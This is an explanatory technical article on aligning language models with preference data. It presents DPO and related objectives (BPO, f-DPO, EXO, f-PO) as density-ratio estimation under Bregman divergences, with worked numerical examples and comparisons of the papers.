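# Preference learning as density-ratio estimation: Bregman objectives for aligning language models

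## Preference data, direct preference optimization and density-ratio estimation

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training that uses people's judgements about which answers are better. Before it begins, the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good answers to prompts. Imitation is limited because good answers contain little information about what makes one answer better than another and none about bad answers. Preference data provide this information, and developers use them to make models more helpful and less prone to harmful or false output. This work is usually called alignment, which here means bringing a model's behaviour closer to what people want from it.

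Given a prompt x, a language model defines a probability distribution over responses. It builds up the probability π(y | x) of each response y token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Preference learning involves ratios such as how much more probable training has made a response, or how much more often annotators choose one response than another. Since 2025, several research groups have treated the whole task as density-ratio estimation, a branch of statistics that uses samples from two distributions to estimate the probability of an outcome under one divided by its probability under the other. They fit the ratio by minimizing a Bregman divergence, a general measure of error with many special cases. The groups disagree about which ratio to fit.

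### Paired and unpaired data

Each record in a paired dataset holds a prompt x and two responses, y_w and y_l. An annotator read both responses and preferred y_w (the subscripts stand for winner and loser).

Unpaired data consist of single responses, each labeled good or bad, for example by a chatbot user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, point out that comparisons are slow and expensive to collect at scale, whereas these labels accumulate from ordinary use. An earlier method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, also trains on such labels. Its loss comes from prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

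One can always turn paired data into unpaired data by splitting each pair into one good and one bad response, but this discards the record of which responses were compared. A response that narrowly lost to an excellent one then gets the same label as a terrible response.

Paired and unpaired preference data lead to different ratios. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs, and its method, Bregman preference optimization, estimates the odds that each comparison goes the other way. Higuchi and Suzuki use unpaired labels and estimate the ratio between the distributions of bad and good responses. Both methods start from the same older framework of rewards and reference policies.

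### Rewards and the reference policy

Annotators disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so a model of their choices has to give probabilities. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a numerical reward r(x, y) and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

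P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring y_1 equal the reward difference. If the rewards are equal, annotators choose each response 50% of the time. If they differ by 1, annotators choose the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2.2, about 90%. Because only the difference matters, adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt does not change any predicted preference.

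The Bradley–Terry assumption can fail. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 70% of comparisons. Each preference has log-odds of about 0.85, but reward differences around a cycle must sum to zero, so no rewards can reproduce all three. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that likelihood training under the Bradley–Terry model cannot recover any of the preferences in a certain class. They worry that with such annotators, more data may not bring the model closer to what people prefer.

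Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley–Terry model in two stages. First, developers train a separate reward model to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. Then they train the policy to produce responses with high reward, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The second stage maximizes

E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π means the average over responses generated by the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is the frozen starting model, usually produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is E_π[log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy moves away from the reference. The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty stabilizes training and limits reward hacking, in which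 a policy produces text that the reward model scores highly but that is no better.

### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs an extra model and a reinforcement-learning loop, which makes it compute-intensive and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that avoids both by using the fact that the maximization above has an exact solution.

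To see it, define a new distribution by reweighting the reference policy according to reward:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. The RLHF objective equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when π = π_opt, so π_opt is the optimum.

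Knowing this is of little direct use, since nobody can sum over all possible responses to compute Z(x). But one can read the formula backwards and express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model only differences of rewards count, so it cancels. What remains is the reward margin, written m throughout:

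m = β [ log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ].

In words, m is β times the gap between the preferred and the rejected response in how far training has raised their log-probabilities above the reference. The policy's predicted probability for the observed comparison is σ(m), and DPO minimizes the average of

−log σ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)).

This is the ordinary logistic regression loss, computed on fixed data without sampling from the policy. It has no explicit KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL penalty as implicit in the loss, through the π_ref in the margin. Rafailov and his co-authors reported that DPO matched or beat existing RLHF methods, including PPO-based ones, with almost no tuning.

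The scale of m is easy to misjudge. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so m is 0 for every pair. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the log gap is log 4. Multiplying by β gives m of only 0.14, which moves the predicted preference from 50% to about 53%. To predict the preference with 90% confidence, the policy has to change the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. Such a large factor is possible because a response may run to hundreds of tokens, over which small changes multiply.

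The target policy of a loss is the policy that would minimize it given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. For DPO, this is π_opt, the same optimum that RLHF seeks, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The policy's predicted odds that the rejected response is preferred are R = exp(−m), so a small R means the policy confidently favors the chosen response. The DPO loss is log(1 + R). Statisticians had studied a loss of this form for years as one of several ways to estimate a ratio.

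### Why estimate a ratio directly

Density-ratio estimation uses samples from a numerator distribution p and a denominator distribution q to learn the ratio ρ(z) = p(z) / q(z) for every outcome z. Much of the interest in it came from covariate shift, where the inputs a system receives in use are distributed differently from its training inputs, but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. A spam filter faces this when the mix of incoming mail changes. Weighting each training example by the ratio of its input's density in use to its density in training removes the resulting bias. The older literature calls this density ratio the importance.

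Estimating p and q separately and then dividing works badly, because division magnifies errors where the denominator is small. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.1 under p and 0.02 under q, so the true ratio is 5. Estimating q as 0.01 would double the ratio to 10. The same error of 0.01 in a denominator of 0.5 would change a ratio by only about 2%. The probabilities of rare outcomes are also the hardest to estimate from a sample, and in high dimensions almost every outcome is rare.

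A more general reason to estimate the ratio directly is that estimating both distributions is a harder problem, since they determine the ratio but can't be recovered from it. *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* (Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues, 2009) connects this with Vapnik's principle, the advice to avoid density estimation because it is often harder than the task it serves. Direct estimation doesn't solve every problem with ratios, because the true ratio may be enormous where q is close to zero. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues) addresses this by putting a mixture of both distributions in the denominator.

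For language models, the split between what is known and what is unknown is a little unusual. A computer can calculate the probability that the policy or the reference policy gives to any response, and so can calculate the modelled ratio. It can't calculate the true ratio, because that depends on the unknown distribution behind the data, whether that means the annotators' odds for a given pair or the probability of a response among the good ones.

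### How a Bregman divergence becomes a loss

Fitting a modelled ratio g(z) to the true ratio ρ(z) resembles regression, except that the data contain no observed values of ρ(z). Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, showed how one technique avoids this problem for a whole family of error measures.

Take a strictly convex function h, the generator. Draw its tangent line at g and measure how far the curve lies above that line at ρ:

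D(ρ, g) = h(ρ) − h(g) − h′(g)(ρ − g).

This quantity D is the Bregman divergence generated by h. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so D is positive unless g = ρ, where it is zero. With h(t) = (t − 1)² / 2, D is half the squared error. Most other choices of h make D asymmetric in ρ and g.

Now average D over the denominator distribution q and sort the terms. The average of h(ρ) doesn't involve the model, so it drops out. The average of h′(g)g − h(g) involves only the model, evaluated on samples from q. The awkward term is the average of h′(g)ρ, since it contains the unknown ratio. But averaging over q means multiplying by q(z) and summing, and q(z) · ρ(z) = p(z). The unknown ratio has turned an average over q into an average over p. What is left to minimize is

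E_q[h′(g)g − h(g)] − E_p[h′(g)].

Both terms are expectations, so sample averages can estimate them. Higuchi and Suzuki expand their loss for unpaired data this way, with one average over the good responses and the other over the bad responses.

The loss reaches its minimum, −E_q[h(ρ)], when the ratio is fitted perfectly. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori show that this minimum is, up to sign, an f-divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the generator of the logistic loss, the divergence corresponds to how well a classifier could tell the two sets of samples apart.

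### Four generators and where they came from

Each classical method of density-ratio estimation corresponds to a choice of h. The table omits constant terms from the losses, and its last column gives the second derivative h″, which the example below uses.

| Method | Generator h(t) | Loss to minimize | h″(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_q[log(1 + g)] + E_p[log(1 + 1/g)] | 1 / (t(1 + t)) |
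| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_q[g] − E_p[log g] | 1/t |
| LSIF | (t − 1)² / 2 | ½ E_q[g²] − E_p[g] | 1 |
| Basu's power divergence | (t^(1+λ) − t) / λ, with λ > 0 | E_q[g^(1+λ)] − (1 + 1/λ) E_p[g^λ] | (1 + λ) t^(λ−1) |

Logistic regression is the most familiar of these. It trains a classifier on the combined samples to predict which sample each point came from. By Bayes' theorem, the classifier's odds that a point came from p, corrected for the sizes of the two samples, estimate the ratio. Any standard classification software can fit the classifier.

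Since g(z) · q(z) should equal p(z), the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) picks the g that brings the two as close as possible in KL divergence. Masashi Sugiyama, Taiji Suzuki and four co-authors described it in 2008 in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. Unlike the loss in the table, their version requires g to average exactly 1 over the denominator samples, because otherwise g · q wouldn't be a probability distribution.

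*A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) introduced least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which fits the density ratio by squared error, largely for computational reasons. If the modelled ratio is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions and the weights may take either sign, the best weights solve a single system of linear equations, and a cross-validation score takes little extra computation. In the paper's experiments, this variant was about as accurate as the best existing method and faster. Language models can use the same squared-error objective but don't get this speed advantage, because their output is not a linear function of their parameters.

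Basu's power divergence connects KLIEP and LSIF. Its loss approaches that of KLIEP as λ approaches 0, and is exactly twice that of LSIF at λ = 1. Multiplying h by a positive constant doesn't move the minimum, but it scales the gradients and so acts like a change of learning rate. This matters when comparing papers that scale h differently. Kim and colleagues, for example, use (t − 1)² for LSIF and half the logistic generator in the table.

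Recent alignment papers sometimes credit these methods differently. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, attribute LSIF to a 2006 paper by Jiayuan Huang and co-authors, and Kim and colleagues list that paper among their references for it. Huang and co-authors actually introduced kernel mean matching, which weights the denominator samples so that their averages agree with those of the numerator samples across a very rich set of features. Kato and Teshima (2020) therefore classify it as moment matching. The confusion is understandable because Sugiyama and colleagues prove that, for one particular kernel model and without regularization, kernel mean matching and least-squares fitting give the same solution. Credit for KLIEP should be shared, since Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama themselves cite work by XuanLong Nguyen and co-authors alongside the 2008 paper.

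### A three-outcome example

A small example shows what the generator does. Suppose there are three outcomes, with numerator distribution (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and denominator distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), so the true ratios are 3, 1 and 0.2. Suppose also that the model can only represent ratios of the form (u, 1, 1/u), where u is a single number. Matching the first ratio requires u = 3, but matching the third requires u = 5, so no u fits both.

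For KLIEP, substituting the model into the loss gives 0.2u + 0.5/u − 0.5 log u, plus a constant. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.2u² − 0.5u − 0.5 = 0, so u ≈ 3.27. The logistic regression loss, 1.4 log(1 + u) − 1.1 log u, is smallest at u = 11/3 ≈ 3.67. For LSIF, solving 0.2u − 0.6 + 0.1/u² − 0.5/u³ = 0 gives u ≈ 3.04. These values are calculated from exact expectations, so sampling noise does not affect them.

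| Loss | Fitted u | Fitted ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Basu, λ = 2 | 3.00 | 3.00, 1, 0.33 |
| LSIF | 3.04 | 3.04, 1, 0.33 |
| KLIEP | 3.27 | 3.27, 1, 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 3.67 | 3.67, 1, 0.27 |
| True ratios | none fits | 3, 1, 0.20 |

The differences come from h″(g), which weights the mismatch g − ρ at each outcome in the derivative of the loss. LSIF weights all mismatches equally, so an error of 0.1 counts the same whether the ratio is 3 or 0.2. The third outcome's error is small in absolute terms, so the fit stays close to 3. KLIEP weights the mismatch by 1/g, which makes the third outcome's weight u² times the first's, or around 11 times at the fitted value. For logistic regression the factor is u³, or about 49. The more a generator emphasizes small ratios, the further u moves towards 5.

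Each estimate is best by its own measure, so the choice between them depends on how the ratio will be used. If the ratios will weight a training loss, absolute errors matter and LSIF does well. In preference learning, the reward margin is the negative logarithm of a ratio, so errors on a logarithmic scale matter and the comparison changes. On that scale, LSIF is off by 0.01 on the first ratio and 0.50 on the third, while logistic regression is off by 0.20 and 0.31.

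The original KLIEP constrains the fitted ratios to satisfy 0.2u + 0.3 + 0.5/u = 1, which allows only u = 1 and u = 2.5. The second has the higher likelihood, but it lies outside the range from 3 to 5. Requiring g · q to be a proper distribution hurts the fit considerably when the model is this inflexible, which is one reason to check which version of KLIEP a paper uses.

If the model can instead take any three positive values, all of these losses recover 3, 1 and 0.2 exactly, since every Bregman divergence is zero only at the true ratio. With a finite sample, they all return the observed frequency under p divided by the observed frequency under q, which is the naive method of estimating two distributions and dividing. The advantage of direct estimation therefore depends on a model that shares information between outcomes, and the fit of such a model to a finite sample generally depends on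 the generator. The choice of h matters when the fit is imperfect, whether because the model is too rigid, optimization stops early or data are limited.

### What statisticians knew about the choice

Jing Qin showed in 1998 that logistic regression has the lowest variance in large samples among a broad class of estimators, provided the classifier has the right form. Sugiyama and colleagues review this result but expect the form to usually be wrong in practice. The guarantee then no longer holds, and they recommend fitting by KL divergence, as KLIEP does.

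Outliers are a reason to choose a larger λ in Basu's divergence. In the equations that determine the fit, this divergence multiplies each sample's contribution to KLIEP by g^λ, so samples where the modelled ratio is below 1 count for less as λ grows. An outlier in the numerator sample therefore has less influence on the fit if it falls where the model gives p little weight relative to q. Sugiyama and colleagues tested this by drawing 300 points from each of two one-dimensional normal distributions and replacing up to 30% of one sample with outliers. They repeated the experiment 100 times and scored KLIEP and LSIF on clean data using KLIEP's own loss. With few outliers KLIEP did better, as expected given that choice of loss. As the share of outliers rose, KLIEP's error grew quickly, while LSIF's grew slowly. Outliers in the numerator harmed KLIEP more than outliers in the denominator.

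Although LSIF was more robust, its results varied much more from run to run, probably because downweighting reduces the effective sample size. In a second demonstration, the true ratio had a high peak and a lower one, and as λ increased from 0 to 3, the fitted curve concentrated on the high peak and stopped capturing the lower one. This is desirable if the lower peak consists of outliers, but if it is a genuine part of the distribution, the method discards real structure, and the loss provides no way to distinguish the two cases. Sugiyama and colleagues left the choice of λ open, suggesting cross-validation against a fixed measure of error. They had no result on the robustness of logistic regression.

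It is unclear how much of this transfers to preference learning. Mislabelled comparisons are common and somewhat like outliers, but a language model with billions of parameters is very different from a kernel model fitted to one-dimensional data. The theoretical reason for trying other generators still applies. Kim and colleagues note that DPO often fails to reach its target policy in practice, because model capacity is limited and optimization is imperfect, and that the policy it reaches instead depends on the form of the loss.

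## Matching the odds of each comparison

Because DPO often falls short of its target policy, one option is to keep the target and try other losses. Bregman preference optimization (BPO), which Kim and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, provides a family of such losses. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every loss in the family leads to DPO's target policy. Each one needs only the four log-probabilities that DPO already computes for a pair, which are those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference policy. Switching losses takes a few lines of code and no extra training time.

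### A policy as a set of ratios

Kim and colleagues describe DPO's target policy without a reward or a partition function, by dividing the probabilities of two responses to the same prompt. The partition function cancels, as it does in DPO's margin, and under the Bradley–Terry model the remaining reward difference is the log-odds of the preference. If annotators prefer y_w to y_l with probability p, then

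π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] · (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

The right-hand side contains only the reference policy and the annotators' odds. With β = 0.1, even a 60% preference multiplies the reference ratio by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58.

These ratios determine the whole policy, because probabilities sum to one. Suppose three responses A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and β = 0.5. Annotators prefer B to A with odds of 2 to 1 and are evenly split between C and A. Then B should be (0.3 / 0.5) · 2² = 2.4 times as probable as A, and C should be 0.4 times as probable as A. The relative weights 1, 2.4 and 0.4 add up to 3.8, so the target probabilities for A, B and C are 0.26, 0.63 and 0.11.

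Dividing by 3.8 normalizes the probabilities, as the partition function would have done. A language model does this automatically, since its token probabilities sum to one at every step, so it is enough to train the ratios. For the general result, Kim and colleagues rely on earlier work on generative models of discrete data, which showed that such a set of ratios, called a concrete score, identifies the distribution.

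The example works only if annotators also prefer B to C with odds of 2 to 1, because a policy's ratio of A to C always equals its ratio of A to B times its ratio of B to C. Cyclic preferences break this rule, so no policy can match them all.

### From the unknown odds to a usable loss

The data ratio is the odds that the comparison goes the other way:

R_data = (1 − p) / p.

The model ratio is the policy's estimate of these odds:

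R = exp(−m) = [π(y_l | x) π_ref(y_w | x) / (π(y_w | x) π_ref(y_l | x))]^β.

If annotators choose y_w 80% of the time, the data ratio is 0.25, and the policy matches it when the reward margin is log 4, or about 1.39. The policy equals the target policy if and only if R = R_data for every pair.

The Bregman divergence between the two ratios, averaged over observed comparisons, is

E[h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)(R_data − R)].

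Expanding it as before leaves the average of h′(R)R − h(R) minus the average of h′(R) · R_data. The first average contains only the model ratio, but the second can't be computed directly because a preference dataset records which response won, not the odds.

To deal with it, consider a single pair of responses, a and b, and let p be the probability that annotators choose a. Write r for the model ratio when a wins. When b wins, the two responses trade places, so the model ratio becomes 1/r and the data ratio becomes p / (1 − p). The average over the two outcomes is

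p · h′(r) · (1 − p)/p + (1 − p) · h′(1/r) · p/(1 − p) = (1 − p) h′(r) + p h′(1/r).

The unknown odds have cancelled against the probabilities of the outcomes. The right-hand side is also an average that data can estimate. With probability p, a wins, the model ratio is r, and the corresponding term is h′ at its inverse, 1/r. With probability 1 − p, b wins, the model ratio is 1/r, and the term is again h′ at its inverse, which is now r. The whole expression is therefore the average of h′(1/R) over observed comparisons, and the loss becomes

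h′(R)R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

The objective differs from the Bregman divergence only by a constant. In density-ratio estimation terms, the observed comparisons are a sample from the denominator distribution. Swapping the winner and loser in each comparison gives a sample from the numerator distribution, so one dataset supplies both samples.

Kim and colleagues prove that the target policy minimizes this loss for any strictly convex, twice continuously differentiable h. They assume full support, meaning that either response in a comparison can be preferred with positive probability, and that both the reference policy and the target policy give every response positive probability. The Bradley–Terry model implies the first condition, since σ never reaches 0 or 1. The proof also needs the data distribution to cover every pair of responses.

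Strictly, a chain of comparisons linking all the responses would be enough. Real datasets fall far short of this, because they typically contain one pair per prompt and one label per pair. With only one label, the observed odds against the winner are zero, which no finite margin can match. The theorem identifies the loss's target policy, but how close training gets to it depends on how well the language model generalizes from one pair to another.

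### The losses

DPO comes from half the logistic generator, h(R) = ½[R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R)]. Its derivative is h′(R) = ½[log R − log(1 + R)]. Substituting gives h′(R)R − h(R) = ½ log(1 + R) and −h′(1/R) = ½ log(1 + R). These two terms add up to log(1 + R), which is the DPO loss.

The table gives this loss and the others, leaving out constants. The last column is the derivative of the loss with respect to R.

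| Generator | BPO loss | Derivative G(R) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (DPO) | log(1 + R) | 1 / (1 + R) |
| KLIEP | R + log R | 1 + 1/R |
| LSIF, with h = (R − 1)² | R² − 2/R | 2R + 2/R² |
| Basu's power divergence | R^(1+λ) − (1 + 1/λ) R^(−λ) | (1 + λ)(R^λ + R^(−λ−1)) |
| Scaled Basu (SBA) | [R^(1+λ)/(1 + λ) − R^(−λ)/λ] / s | (R^λ + R^(−λ−1)) / s |

We can check with an example that the loss R + log R has the right minimum. If annotators choose one response 80% of the time, the average loss is 0.8(R + log R) + 0.2(1/R − log R). Its derivative is zero when 0.8R² + 0.6R − 0.2 = 0. The positive root is R = 0.25, which is the data ratio, 0.2/0.8.

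### Gradient size and the role of λ

Kim and colleagues call G(R) the gradient magnitude. For a general generator it is

G(R) = h″(R)R + h″(1/R)/R².

Strict convexity makes h″ positive, except possibly at isolated points, so G is positive too, and every observed comparison pushes its own R down and its margin up. The generator affects training only by setting the size of each push. A training step adds up the pushes from a whole batch, which point in different directions in the model's parameter space, so changing their relative sizes changes the direction of the step.

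Part of the difference between generators is only scale. At the start of training, R = 1 for every pair, and G is 0.5 for DPO, 2 for KLIEP and 4 for LSIF. In Basu's divergence, the factor 1 + λ only changes the scale. SBA removes this factor and divides by a constant s. With s = 4, G is 0.5 at R = 1 for every λ, the same as for DPO.

In the dialogue experiments, training with the unscaled Basu loss failed with invalid numbers at λ = 1.2 and above, while SBA still trained at λ = 3. Kim and colleagues blame excessively large gradients, and they measured gradient norms that grew with λ for the unscaled loss but stayed close to DPO's for SBA. It's a little puzzling that the scale matters so much, because these runs used RMSprop, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a constant factor should mostly cancel. Gradient clipping or numerical overflow might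 explain the difference.

The effect of λ is easier to see on the margin than on R. Since R = exp(−m), a comparison exerts a force of R · G(R) on its margin. The next table gives this force for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly (R = 4), a pair at the start of training (R = 1), and two pairs that the policy ranks correctly with increasing confidence. All SBA rows use s = 4.

| Loss | R = 4 | R = 1 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.01 |
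|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| SBA, λ = −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| SBA, λ = 0 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| SBA, λ = 0.5 | 2.13 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2.50 |
| SBA, λ = 1 | 4.06 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 25.00 |

DPO exerts little force on a pair once the policy separates it. At λ = −0.5, the SBA loss is the square root of R, and its force fades similarly but more slowly. At λ = 0, the force levels off at 0.25. For positive λ, it grows without limit as the policy becomes more confident about the pair. Kim and colleagues therefore describe λ as controlling whether training prioritizes confident or uncertain pairs. They found that larger values of λ widen the spread of the trained model's reward margins. Replacing λ with −1 − λ leaves the formula for G unchanged, so values below −0.5 give the same losses as values above it.

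A loss can push ever harder on pairs that are already far apart and still have its minimum in the right place, because the opposite outcome pushes back even harder. At λ = 1, a comparison with R = 0.25 exerts a force of 1.02. If the other response wins, R is 4 and the force is 4.06. For every generator, the reversed comparison exerts 1/R times as much force, so the two forces balance exactly when the reversed outcome is R times as frequent. If a pair appears in only one order, nothing pushes back directly, which is one reason the experiments needed a floor under R.

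### Putting other ratios into the loss

The generator h and the model ratio R are separate ingredients, so one can keep h and change R. The most prominent example is SimPO, which Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen introduced in 2024. SimPO drops the reference policy, divides each log-probability by the length of the response (|y|, in tokens), and asks for a minimum gap γ between the two responses. Its model ratio is

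R = exp(γ − β [log π(y_w | x)/|y_w| − log π(y_l | x)/|y_l|]).

With the logistic generator, the loss is log(1 + R), which is the SimPO loss. Kim and colleagues replace the logistic generator with SBA and adjust s because this R starts near exp(γ) instead of 1. They use SBA with this R for their benchmark model, which is based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

The proof doesn't apply to SimPO. It removed the data ratio by swapping the two responses, which requires R to become 1/R. In SimPO's ratio, γ keeps its sign after the swap, so the product of the two ratios is exp(2γ) rather than 1. The target therefore depends on the generator. With γ = 1 and an 80% preference, the logistic loss is lowest when β times the gap in average log-probability is 2.15, while the SBA loss with λ = −0.5 is lowest at 1.39.

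The second number is log 4, the same as it would be without γ. At λ = −0.5 the loss is the square root of R, so γ multiplies every pair's loss by the same constant and doesn't change where the minimum is. The SimPO experiments use λ = −0.5, though for a second base model, Mistral-7B, Kim and colleagues also mixed in some of the logistic loss, whose minimum does depend on γ. This doesn't make SimPO with SBA a bad loss, but the theorem doesn't apply to it, so its benchmark results can't confirm the theorem.

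### Changing the regularizer: f-DPO

Other generalizations of DPO start from different parts of its derivation. f-DPO changes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which allows a policy to abandon many reasonable responses and concentrate on a few. To preserve more diversity, *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a general f-divergence, the average of f(π / π_ref) over responses from the reference policy, where f is convex and f(1) = 0.

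Maximizing reward under this penalty gives the condition

β f′(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − c(x) + a(y).

The constant c(x) makes the probabilities sum to one and cancels when one compares two responses. The term a(y) comes from the requirement that no probability be negative. It would not cancel, but it can be nonzero only for a response whose probability has fallen to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to functions whose derivative f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. Under such a penalty every response keeps some probability, a(y) vanishes, and the margin becomes

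β f′(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β f′(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

The loss is −log σ of this margin. Reverse KL, with f′(u) = log u + 1, gives back DPO. Forward KL, with f′(u) = −1/u, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with f′(u) = log(2u / (1 + u)), also qualify. The chi-squared divergence does not, because its derivative 2(u − 1) is defined at zero. Later work adapted a chi-squared penalty to the same framework, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes that penalty as more aggressive regularization meant to reduce over-optimization.

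Different penalties lead to very different policies. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, annotators prefer the first 80% of the time, and β = 0.1. DPO's target policy gives the second response a probability of about one in a million, while the target under a forward KL penalty gives it about 3.5%. Both policies reproduce the 80% preference when each is evaluated with its own margin formula.

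Kim and colleagues count the change of target as a failure to preserve optimality. This is accurate if the standard is DPO's own target, but f-DPO is meant to change that target. Someone who thinks one in a million is far too low for a response that a fifth of annotators prefer has a reason to choose f-DPO, and changing h in BPO would not help. The two methods can also be combined. Swapping the responses inverts the f-DPO ratio, so the BPO theorem applies to it, and every h leads to the corresponding f-DPO target.

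Both papers at one point give this target as π_ref times the inverse of f′ evaluated at r/β, divided by a normalizing constant. This is wrong for most divergences because the constant c(x) belongs inside the inverse function, where Wang and colleagues put it in their full derivation. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that the target depends on f.

### Matching the whole distribution: EXO and f-PO

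*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) keeps DPO's target but changes the measure of distance to it. Maximizing the RLHF objective is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π_opt). The paper shows that DPO, when extended to many responses per prompt with rewards in place of hard labels, minimizes KL(π_opt ‖ π) instead. Both divergences are zero at the target policy π_opt, but their minimizers differ when the model can't represent it. The paper cites a proof that models which generate text token by token can't represent every distribution of this kind.

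Minimizing KL(π_opt ‖ π) spreads the policy out, sometimes over poor responses, because this divergence is large when the policy gives little probability to responses that are likely under the target. KL(π ‖ π_opt) is large when the policy produces responses that are unlikely under the target, so minimizing it concentrates the policy on the target's main peaks. Ji and colleagues prefer the second because the quality of the responses a model generates is what matters in use.

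Efficient exact optimization (EXO) draws K responses from the reference policy and forms two distributions over them. The first weights each response in proportion to (π / π_ref)^β, and the second in proportion to exp(r). EXO minimizes the KL divergence from the first to the second. As K grows, the direction of its gradient approaches that of the RLHF objective's gradient, regardless of the model's limitations.

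To illustrate the difference, they trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews with positive sentiment and compared the policies on 256 samples for one randomly chosen prompt. EXO stayed close to the optimal policy on responses that are likely under the reference policy, while DPO gave too much weight to unlikely ones. This fits the theory, but one prompt in the main comparison is weak evidence, and their appendix adds only more plots of the same kind.

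*f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) extends EXO from KL to any f-divergence between the policy and the target, with DPO and EXO as special cases. The names of the divergences vary between papers. Han and colleagues call KL(π_opt ‖ π) reverse KL, whereas Ji and colleagues call it forward KL. In f-DPO, reverse KL is the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

In its full form, f-PO needs a reward for each of the K sampled responses, and sums over these responses estimate the partition functions. Kim and colleagues object that this gives up DPO's simplicity because it requires training a reward model first. They add that the guarantee assumes a correct reward and infinitely many samples. Infinitely many samples are unnecessary if the policy is flexible enough. Even with K = 2, the divergence between the policy's predicted preference and the true preference p is zero only when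 they agree, and agreement on every pair is enough to identify the target policy. The main difficulty is that ordinary preference data contain only labels, not p.

### What happens when labels replace probabilities

For ordinary pairs, Han and colleagues replace the true preference probability by 1 − ε for the winner and ε for the loser, with ε a small positive number. Writing M = σ(m) for the policy's predicted preference, their loss is

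(1 − ε) f(M / (1 − ε)) + ε f((1 − M) / ε).

When annotators disagree, this averages the distance to one near-certain answer and the distance to the opposite near-certain answer. In general that average is not lowest at p. EXO's pairwise loss has the same problem. Its minimum is at

m = (2p − 1) log((1 − ε) / ε),

whereas the true log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)). With ε = 0.001, a preference of 60% becomes a prediction of 80%, and a preference of 80% becomes 98%. The answer also depends on ε, a setting that exists only to keep the loss finite.

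DPO avoids the problem because its loss depends linearly on the label, so averaging over labels has the same effect as using the true probability. BPO extends this property to a family of losses, because the unknown ratio appears in the Bregman divergence only in a linear term and in h(R_data), which is a constant. An f-divergence generally lacks this structure.

Kim and colleagues argue against pairwise f-PO using one example, the Jeffrey divergence, for which f(u) = (u − 1) log u. They drop the label smoothing and the second term of the loss, leaving (M − 1) log M, which equals −log(M^(1−M)). Since M^(1−M) lies between 0 and 1, they treat it as the model's probability for the observed outcome and apply the standard result on maximum likelihood. They conclude that the minimum satisfies p = M^(1−M), so M can equal p only if p is 0 or 1.

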